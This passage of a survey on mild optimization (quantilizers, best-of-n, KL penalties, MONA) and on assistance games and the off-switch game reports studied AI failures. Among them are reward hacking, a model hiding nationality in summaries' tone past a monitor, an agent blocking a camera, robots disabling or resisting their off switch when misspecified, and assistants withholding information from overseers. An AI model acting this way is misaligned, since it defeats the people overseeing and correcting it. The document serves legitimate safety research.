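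Human behavior has the opposite weakness, since it may contain too few good plans. If people would find a working cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about a billionth to find it reliably. The bound then allows risk to increase a billionfold.

Repeated choices weaken the bound as well. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps in a row, and a person would take each with probability 0.1. A person would cause the disaster once in a thousand attempts. But if all three steps score highly, an agent that applies 0.1-quantilization separately at each step takes all three every time. In general, the factor grows from 1/q to (1/q)^T after T steps. Quantilizing once over complete plans restores the factor of 1/q, but the agent is then only as good as the best tenth of complete human plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences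 of decisions in which the harm is an unknown penalty added to the reward, and gives an efficient algorithm.

### Tests with human demonstrations

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) examined what happens if the utility function leaves out benefits as well as harms. The demonstrations might then contain terrible actions whose harm is offset, on average, by wonderful ones. A quantilizer could drop the wonderful actions and keep the terrible ones. Carey proved that if the omitted part of the reward has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee. If the omitted harms have a limit but the omitted benefits don't, the best guarantee always comes from either imitation or full optimization, not from a quantilizer between the two.

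Carey also ran three experiments. In each, people's recorded play served as the base distribution, and the agent received a flawed reward.

- In Mountain Car, the agent earned reward for being far to the right when it should have reached a finish line quickly. Carey used 901 recorded attempts.
- In Hopper, the agent earned reward for leaning forward when it should have hopped forward without falling. There were 3,835 attempts.
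- In Video Pinball, the reward was the game's own score, but the designer did not want the agent to trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. There were 380 games.

In all three games, agents that maximized the flawed reward exploited it and did badly by the true standard, while the quantilizers did better. But only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat an agent that copied all the demonstrations. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball was the only game where the theorem applied.

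Small samples may be part of the reason. The theorem assumes that the agent has the exact base distribution, while Carey's agents learned from recordings, and the best tenth of 380 games is only 38 games. This difficulty remains, and one participant in a discussion on the newsletter of the research group Forethought said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Keeping the best of n answers

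Developers often have a language model write several answers to a question and keep the one that a reward model scores highest, a method called best-of-n sampling. This method can return an answer only if the model writes it at least once in n attempts, which is at most n times as likely as writing it in a single attempt. This bound is the condition in Taylor's proof with q equal to 1/n. If a model writes a harmful answer in 0.1% of attempts, best-of-10 returns one at most 1% of the time.

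The two methods differ because best-of-n returns a mediocre answer whenever all n attempts are mediocre. With ten attempts, the chosen answer averages the 91st percentile of the model's answers, by the reward model's score. A 0.1-quantilizer averages the 95th percentile under the same bound. To approximate a quantilizer, a developer could collect 100 answers and pick one of the best ten at random.

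A larger n permits more risk for less and less improvement. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) models the true quality of answers as normally distributed and shows that even a perfect judge's choice improves only in proportion to √(2 log n). Going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises the best answer's expected quality from about 1.5 to 3.2 standard deviations above average, while the permitted risk grows a hundredfold.

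With an imperfect judge, more attempts can make the result worse. Suppose an answer's true value equals its percentile in the judge's ranking, from 0 to 1, except that the top 1% are tricks worth nothing. The expected true value is 0.49 with one attempt, 0.81 with ten and 0.36 with a hundred. A 0.1-quantilizer scores 0.85, but a 0.01-quantilizer scores 0 because it picks only tricks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point where the true value starts to fall the hacking threshold and derives an equation for it. The equation contains the true reward, so designers need at least an estimate of what the reward model was supposed to measure.

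*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the loss from using best-of-n grows with √n times the reward model's error, until it reaches a ceiling. Developers might prefer to correct the reward model, but this can take a lot of data. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that covering all of K separate kinds of bad answer takes on the order of K log K labeled examples, even if developers sample from the most favorable distribution.

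Best-of-n thus has the same guarantee as a quantilizer. Its rate of harm is at most n times that of the language model it samples from, so the bound is weak if the model often behaves badly. The bound also compounds when an agent uses best-of-n for every step of a long task, as it does for a quantilizer.

### What a KL penalty leaves open

A KL penalty, the usual safeguard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, also keeps a model close to a reference. For a policy π and base distribution D, it charges for

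KL(π‖D) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/D(a)).

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the factor by which the policy has raised each action's probability, averaged over the policy's own actions. A quantilizer limits the largest factor, whereas a KL penalty limits only this average.

The KL divergence of a 0.1-quantilizer is log 10, or about 2.3 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the base distribution takes some harmful action once in a million times, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 100,000. Another policy with the same divergence could take it about one time in five and otherwise act exactly like the base distribution. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the known limit on the divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for ten answers. Best-of-n also strictly caps each action's probability relative to the base distribution, but this cannot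 be inferred from the divergence alone.

A KL penalty can produce a cap indirectly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight β, the exactly optimal policy never raises a probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1. This cap depends on the range of rewards, so the safeguard is weakest when rewards have no upper limit.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward into true utility V and an error X. If X is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, some policies have an enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the base model, but no more true utility than the base model.

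One can build such a policy by choosing a very high score t and raising the chance of exceeding it to c/t, which raises the average reward by roughly c or more. If c is 10 and the base model exceeds t with probability 1/t³, the divergence is about 0.15 nats when t is 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats when t is a million. The penalty shrinks because the higher t is, the less often the policy has to exceed it to get the same gain in average reward. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit.

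Kwa and colleagues also considered an agent that picks at random from the actions that score above a threshold, which they describe as a possible model of a satisficer. Because the agent draws from a base distribution, it is also a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of the distribution above the threshold. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, the agent's true utility falls back to the base average as the threshold rises. Taylor's bound still holds, but in that case a smaller q permits more risk and eventually brings no benefit.

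Real reward models looked safer. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random sequences with two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with one of them. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They did not find the disaster their theorem allows, though they could search only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Because earlier experiments found that true quality falls under heavy optimization, they suspect that errors and true utility are not independent in practice.

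In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found a problem with the reference itself. Developers want the agent to stay close to what trusted people would do, but the reference is a model that predicts those people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't rule out actions the people would never take, so it must give them some probability, with more going to simple actions than to complicated ones. They prove that, after an unprecedented event, an agent can switch to a nearly reward-maximizing policy with a KL divergence from the reference that depends on how simple the event and the goal are to describe. This divergence doesn't depend directly on how much human behavior the predictor has seen. More data only makes simple unprecedented events scarcer, and does so extremely slowly.

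The proof concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a real one. The language model Mixtral played a student, and an agent trained from the same model played the teacher. The agent earned reward when a separate program classified the student's replies as positive in sentiment. It had a fixed budget of KL divergence for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats. The agent used much of this budget early on to establish a pattern in which neither side said anything. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and continuing the silence used almost none of the remaining budget.

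Another language model rated the untrained teacher's transcripts better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent's behavior probably differed more from that of real teachers than from that of the model imitating them.

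Quantilizers have the same problem. If a model gives a probability of 0.001 to something no person would do, a 0.1-quantilizer based on that model might do it 1% of the time. Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person would give it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. With high probability, an agent that stays close to this predictor stays at least as close to the real person. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the predictor for a large language model.

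### A penalty closer to the quantilizer's cap

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, changed the penalty. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy, and they say that reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy gives less true reward than the base policy. Instead of KL divergence they use chi-squared divergence, which averages the factors themselves rather than their logarithms:

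χ² = E_π[π/D − 1].

A 0.1-quantilizer has a χ² of 9. For the policy that takes a one-in-a-million action a fifth of the time, χ² is about 40,000, although the two have the same KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, if r is the correlation,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

with both gains in standard deviations. This can be applied to a quantilizer. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the top tenth average 1.76 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.9, the formula guarantees a 0.1-quantilizer a true gain of about 0.5. Below a correlation of about 0.81 it guarantees no gain. Taylor's theorem bounds the harm a quantilizer does, while this one gives a condition under which quantilizing is worth doing at all.

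Laidlaw and colleagues also measured how often a policy visits each state, since small changes in individual actions can lead to very different states. In a diabetes treatment simulator, for example, giving slightly less insulin each time saves money but eventually takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The table shows median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The last column uses chi-squared divergence on visits to states and actions, except for the chatbot, where comparing visits is equivalent to comparing actions.

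| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Much of the further improvement came from measuring visits to states, and KL divergence on states did best in the pandemic simulator. For the chatbot, chi-squared's advantage over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The figures for each method also come from the penalty weight that gave it the most true reward, a weakness they share with the first tests of relative reachability.

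Cohen and colleagues call Taylor's quantilization "closely related", Laidlaw and colleagues list it among alternative approaches, and Kwa and colleagues do not cite Taylor's work. None of these papers presents its method as derived from the quantilizer.

### MONA

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues discuss Taylor's idea under the heading of limited optimization. They don't expect limiting the amount of optimization to be worthwhile, because it weakens an agent's planning everywhere. They also discuss limiting how far ahead an agent optimizes, with MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) as their example.

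Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the observation that ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. An agent can therefore learn to do something in step one that makes cheating possible in step two. Under MONA, training credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

chosen action = argmax [immediate reward + approval].

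The overseer approves an action based on how useful it looks for the future, without seeing its actual consequences. An action gets no extra approval if its only merit is that it sets up a trick the overseer doesn't understand.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. Under MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on a hidden set of good tests.

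In a second setting, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same income more doubtfully, and a monitor did not catch it. Under MONA, changing the nationality did not change the decision. In the third setting, a gridworld, an ordinary agent learned to block a camera and collect a reward twice, but a MONA agent did not.

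The approval must not depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the summary, the hidden signals came back. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers.

That last limitation shows why MONA is not mild optimization in Taylor's sense. MONA changes what the agent maximizes, but the agent still takes whatever action scores highest, and nothing limits how far that action departs from trusted behavior. Farquhar and colleagues list quantilization as a separate method and object that the right fraction and distribution are hard to choose. Because MONA, like quantilization, gives up some performance for safety, they do not recommend it for current systems, whose cheating they think developers can still detect and correct.

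### Aspirations instead of a maximum

Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators went further than Taylor and dropped the utility function. In *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* they say their work complements quantilization, which still needs a utility function, or a proxy for one, to rank actions. They doubt that any such function could make a very capable agent behave morally.

Their agent has an aspiration, an acceptable level or range for some quantity. Suppose one action yields 4 units on average, another yields 10, and the aspiration is an average of 6. The agent can take the second action with probability 1/3 and the first with probability 2/3. In a longer task, it sets a new aspiration after each step so that the expected total still meets the original one. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), which cites Taylor, develops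 this method for several quantities at once. Many policies usually meet the same aspiration, so the designers can prefer those that satisfy explicit safety criteria.

This makes aspiration-based agents a successor to the quantilizer in aim more than in method. They have no trusted base distribution, and so no 1/q bound. An action that no person would ever take can still help meet an aspiration, and only the safety criteria can rule it out. The designers therefore have to specify what safe behavior looks like, which Taylor had tried to avoid by using human behavior as the base distribution.

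A common objection is that modest goals can still lead to conflict. An agent that wants only a fixed number of paperclips might decide that the surest way to get them is to stop people from interfering. This applies most directly to an agent that maximizes its chance of success. An agent that only has to meet a target on average doesn't need certainty, but its target doesn't rule out stopping people from interfering either. A quantilizer could also choose that plan, though at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution would.

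## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

Quantilizers take a possibly flawed goal as given and limit how hard an agent pursues it. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the designers instead tell the machine to serve a particular person's preferences without stating what they are, and the machine has to learn them as it works. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

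Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the older method in the name, infers a reward function that would explain someone's observed behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using IRL to give a machine its goals. The first is that a robot that watches its owner get coffee every morning might learn to want coffee itself. Designers can fix this by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximizing its owner's reward. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the owner acts as efficiently as possible, as if no robot were there. A robot learns very little from watching someone quickly make a cup of coffee. It would learn more if the owner explained the steps and showed it where the supplies are, and if it asked what the coffee machine's buttons do.

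### One reward, known to one player

A CIRL game is a Markov decision process with two players, a human and a robot, each with its own set of actions. Its reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the state, both players' actions and a reward parameter θ, which belongs to a set Θ of possible values. The parameter can represent anything that determines the goal, such as the tests a piece of software should pass.

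The game starts with a random draw of the reward parameter θ. Only the human sees θ, but both players know how likely each value was. At every step, the players see the state, act and observe each other's action. Both receive the same reward, but the robot never observes it. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, so the designers don't have to program either behavior.

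Games in which partners know different things are usually extremely hard to solve. CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The human applies the rule to the true θ, and the coordinator learns something about θ from the resulting action. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for one agent with incomplete information. The robot therefore needs to remember only the current state and its current belief about θ.

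The number of rules is still a problem. With four human actions and ten possible goals, the coordinator must choose from about a million rules (4¹⁰) at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. Their method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational.

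### Why the human should teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with a game about office supplies. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples.

| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
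|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

A human working alone would make two staples, but with the robot watching, the human should give up 0.02 to show that the preference is weak. In general, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while the mixed choices are always worth 51. The mixed choice is therefore better than staples when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, better than paperclips when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.55). A human working alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

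They also simulated a robot that learned to navigate a grid from one demonstration. An expert demonstrator went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teaching demonstrator visited several good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot learned better from teaching than from expert play on all three measures. It learned most from a teacher when it assumed the teacher's behavior was somewhat imperfect, because many different rewards can explain the same path if the robot assumes perfect behavior.

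### Learning a reward first, or learning while helping

A designer could also have the robot learn the reward in one phase and maximize it alone in a second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best robot in the second phase acts as if its average estimate of θ were correct. Its remaining uncertainty no longer affects what it should do, because it will receive no more evidence.

In 2020 Rohin Shah and others compared this arrangement with assistance, in which one policy both learns and acts. Because an assistant can plan around what it expects to learn later, it can begin with work that every likely goal requires, put off choices that depend on which goal the human has, and ask only the questions that would change what it does. They also showed that if the human's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant again amounts to solving a POMDP.

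### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

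Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to U being +10 and 0.4 to U being −8. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 3.2 = 2.8. If the robot waits, a perfectly rational human allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does better by 3.2 if it leaves the switch alone. In general, waiting for a rational human is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U] or 0, and is greater than both whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. Utility indifference, a different way to get an agent to accept shutdown, is meant only to make the agent indifferent to the switch.

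The argument depends on the human pressing the switch for a reason. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting would only lose part of the 2.8. Human mistakes have a similar effect. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

6(1 − e) − 3.2e = 6 − 9.2e,

which falls below 2.8 when e is above about 0.35. A robot that is certain of U should wait only for a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

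They also derived a formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human is discerning. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random.

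Later researchers relaxed the assumptions of the off-switch game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves it for any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) modelled a human of limited rationality who sends messages about preferences. They again found that an AI leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

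Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies defers more but produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Designers therefore have to roughly match the robot's uncertainty to its evidence, rather than making it as uncertain as possible.

### When the robot's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examined what happens if programmers misspecify the robot's reward function. In its main example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programming error reverses the sign and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or more whatever θ is, so nothing the human says about θ can make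 it choose the safe action.

In 5% of cases, the robot has the faulty formula and θ is 1, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the game has a negative expected value. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that obeying would waste an opportunity. If the designers instead hard-code obedience to the command, the human can secure an average payoff of 0.9 by asking for the safe action and shutting the robot down if it disobeys. But that protection fails if the robot can find a route on which it never receives the command.

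The off-switch theorem holds under its assumption that the robot's beliefs are correct. Carey objected that people want a shutdown button for exactly the cases where the designers' other assumptions have failed. Smitha Milli and several of the CIRL researchers had proposed a partial remedy, in which the robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts the human's orders. Carey replied that a system protected against some modeling errors is still incorrigible when it has others. He preferred a safeguard that depends on one small, verified component rather than on a correct prior over everything that might matter.

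In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Hadfield-Menell broadly agreed with the suggestion that the benefit of assistance games was that they help people notice problems in how they specify goals. On this view, a designer might learn from the game without building a robot that solves it. This answers the complaint that nobody can write down a correct prior, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the theorem would make a real system safe.

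### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Researchers at MIRI raised a related objection, the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't, so it loses that reason to defer once it has learned all it can.

This can happen quickly in the off-switch example. If further evidence raises the robot's probability that the action is good from 0.6 to 0.99, acting is worth 9.82, and waiting for a human who errs with probability e is worth 9.9 − 9.98e. The robot therefore stops deferring to anyone who errs more than about 0.8% of the time.

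The robot might not even let people keep the switch while it learns. If it can disable the switch, watch people until it knows what the action is worth and then decide, its expected payoff is 6, provided that watching doesn't reduce the payoff and gives the right answer. Waiting for a human who errs one time in ten has an expected payoff of only 5.08. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of their model, in which the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about the goal.

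Defenders of assistance games reply that a robot that has correctly learned what people want should sometimes refuse a mistaken order, as the car should with the toddler. They add that an agent with a long future has good reason to keep gathering evidence before it does anything irreversible. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and her co-authors that supports the first reply. If people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows every order literally.

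These replies assume that the true goal is among those the robot considers and that it interprets people correctly. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a lay account of the dispute, describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. It is unsure only about the color, so it asks only about that. The objection is therefore strongest when combined with Carey's. A robot that has finished learning is dangerous mainly if it has learned the wrong thing, and by then its confidence makes it hard to correct.

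Some researchers have looked for a reason for an AI to defer that doesn't depend on its uncertainty about the goal. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI repeatedly chooses between acting on its own and asking for oversight. The off-switch game is a special case. The AI asks because it has learned to expect rewards for asking, so it can keep asking even when it is certain of the goal, but how well this works depends on those rewards.

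### When neither player sees everything

In the original off-switch game, the human knows exactly what the AI's action is worth, but a person supervising an AI often knows less than the AI does. Garber and colleagues (2024) therefore let each player see only part of the situation in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They found that an AI may then avoid being switched off even when the human is perfectly rational and both play optimally.

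A small example shows why. An assistant can install an update on a computer that is equally likely to be type A or type B, and only the assistant sees the type. The human sees a warning half the time. On type A, the update is worth 4 whether or not there is a warning. On type B, it is worth −10 with a warning and +10 without one. If the assistant always asks, the human does best by refusing whenever there is a warning, and the average result is 3.5. If the assistant asks only about type B and updates type A without asking, the average is 4.5. In the best joint plan, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time.

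Here the assistant could solve the problem by reporting the type of computer. But Garber and colleagues showed that letting the two communicate a limited amount can make the AI defer less, even though more communication never lowers the best result they can achieve.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, proved that a well-meaning assistant can have a reason to keep information from the person it serves. One reason is to learn what the person wants. Someone who can see the prices of two coats may always pick the cheaper one, but with the price tags hidden, the choice reveals which coat they like. This reason disappears if the person can tell the assistant what they want. In some games, though, withholding information is part of the best strategy even when the person plays optimally.

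The assistants in both papers maximize exactly what the human wants, so the human gains from their behavior on average. But an outside observer would see an AI that avoids oversight or hides information, and might not be able to distinguish it from one with bad intentions. This weakens the hope that an assistance game would produce a machine that is easy to supervise.

### The cost of solving the game

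For several years, computation was the practical obstacle. The early games had around ten possible goals or fewer. Hadfield-Menell then supervised an intern on a version in which people don't know their own preferences until they have tried something, as with durian or cilantro. The robot has to estimate what the human believes, and standard POMDP solvers scaled very badly. The intern instead used reinforcement learning to train a neural network, which worked on simple problems where a player repeatedly chooses among several options with uncertain rewards.

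The former intern wrote in *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later* that almost nobody in AI safety had built on that work. According to the essay, assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and the theory was "just not very fruitful". This judgment comes from someone who worked on assistance games, but it draws on one early project.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of games that are easy to solve. In their example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, a human who wants shape A has to put the next block on the side, while a human who wants shape B can put it on the side or on top. A robot using ordinary IRL assumes that the human ignores it. If it initially assigns probability b to shape A, seeing a block on the side raises this to 2b/(1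 + b). When b is 0.2, the new probability is only 1/3, so the robot goes on to build shape B. Whenever b is below 1/3, a human who wants shape A has no move that would stop the robot from building shape B.

The solution is for the robot to assume that the human is trying to teach it the goal. A human who wanted shape B would have put the block on top, since that placement rules out shape A. The robot can therefore infer from a single block on the side that the human wants shape A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best strategy for the whole game, as long as each goal can be matched with its own action.

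Earlier critics worried that such a robot would misread people who are not trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot is at least more responsive to what people do, which gives them more control. This is true in their blocks setting, where the alternative is a robot that nobody can redirect. But with thousands of possible goals and only a few actions, one move couldn't identify the goal.

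### AssistanceZero

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant helps a human build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block. Only the human can see the plan of the house. Both players score 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

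Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It learned to build houses whose plans it knew, but as an assistant to a simulated human it built none of the house. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lowered its reward, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, together with another adjustment, raised its share of the house to 7%. But the new reward made it a different game, and they warn that an assistant trained this way might stop the human from working so that it could do the work itself.

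AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by simulating possible continuations. AlphaZero is given the rules and the score, but an assistant has to work without being told the human's next move or plan, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained the neural network to predict both. The program could then use these predictions to simulate what might happen next. With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158.

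The simulated human also had to behave like a real one. Models that maximized reward built houses much faster than people and predicted their moves badly. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted moves well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combined imitation with planning. They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained the way developers train language models. One had learned to predict what a builder would do next, much as a coding tool completes a line. The other had additional training to imitate an expert helper.

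| Assistant | Simulated human's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction and imitation of a helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Participants in a user study each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player, in random order. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human player at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed others that were wrong for the same reason.

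This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant in a complicated setting. The comparison with other training methods is less decisive. The imitation-trained assistant had only nine recorded sessions with an expert helper to learn from, although Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings to get the best results from it. AssistanceZero practiced in simulated games where the program had the plan and could score every move. The study had no full RLHF baseline, because people find it hard to compare isolated moves such as a step to the left. It also did not test shutdown or a wrong set of possible goals, the cases that worried Carey.

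### Helping without inferring a goal

Other Berkeley researchers pursued assistance without trying to infer a reward. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained coding assistants to increase the programmer's empowerment, roughly the ability to bring about different outcomes. The assistant fills in code while the continuation is predictable and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make.

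The method needs no ratings from people. Ellis and colleagues used 4,138 examples from solutions to programming contest problems. With simulated programmers, their assistants beat all the baselines on the share of problems solved at the first attempt. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred the assistant trained for empowerment 78% of the time.

This kind of assistant leaves decisions to the human and has no belief about θ, so Carey's objection about a wrong prior over rewards does not apply to it. It also can't tell whether the decisions it makes possible are good, and it lacks CIRL's guarantee that the robot will maximize the human's reward.

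### Is human feedback training the industrial form?

Some reviewers have described reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as an industrialized form of reward learning. In both RLHF and CIRL, a machine learns what to aim for from people instead of from a formula that designers write by hand. In the off-switch game, the imperfect human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic the human is. RLHF developers usually fit a reward model by assuming that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), where r is the model's score. The two formulas have the same form, which comes from a model of choice that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, so the similarity does not show that RLHF descends from CIRL.

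RLHF is closer to the two-phase arrangement that CIRL was meant to improve on, because developers fit the reward model before they train the language model on it. The reward model normally gives each answer a single score and does not represent a range of hypotheses about what the user wants. The people who supply the comparisons are usually not the model's later users, so the model was not trained for a game in which the user is the second player.

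This affects when a model should ask. Suppose a user wants a flight to Portland, and the assistant thinks that Oregon is 70% likely and Maine 30%. If the right booking is worth 10 and the wrong one −10, guessing is worth 4. If asking reduces the value by 1 but makes the right booking certain, it is worth 9. An assistant that solves the game asks because it calculates that asking is worth more, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops this kind of reasoning. In RLHF, people usually compare single replies, so the model won't learn to ask unless they rate the question above a confident guess. Developers can also train a model to ask before irreversible steps, as OpenAI's Model Spec requires, but the model then follows a learned norm, possibly without weighing hypotheses about the user's goal.

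The incentives also differ. Under RLHF a model gains by persuading a rater that it has done well, whether or not it has, whereas in an assistance game the reward depends on θ itself, so fooling the human doesn't increase it. In practice, somebody still has to compute that reward during training. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose writing a large set of task descriptions. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant completed it. For coding, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the simulated user can't see. This setup would reward the assistant for asking questions and finding bugs that the user overlooked. But an assistant could still try to fool the judge, and a language model trained this way might learn the right behavior without the uncertainty that was supposed to produce it.

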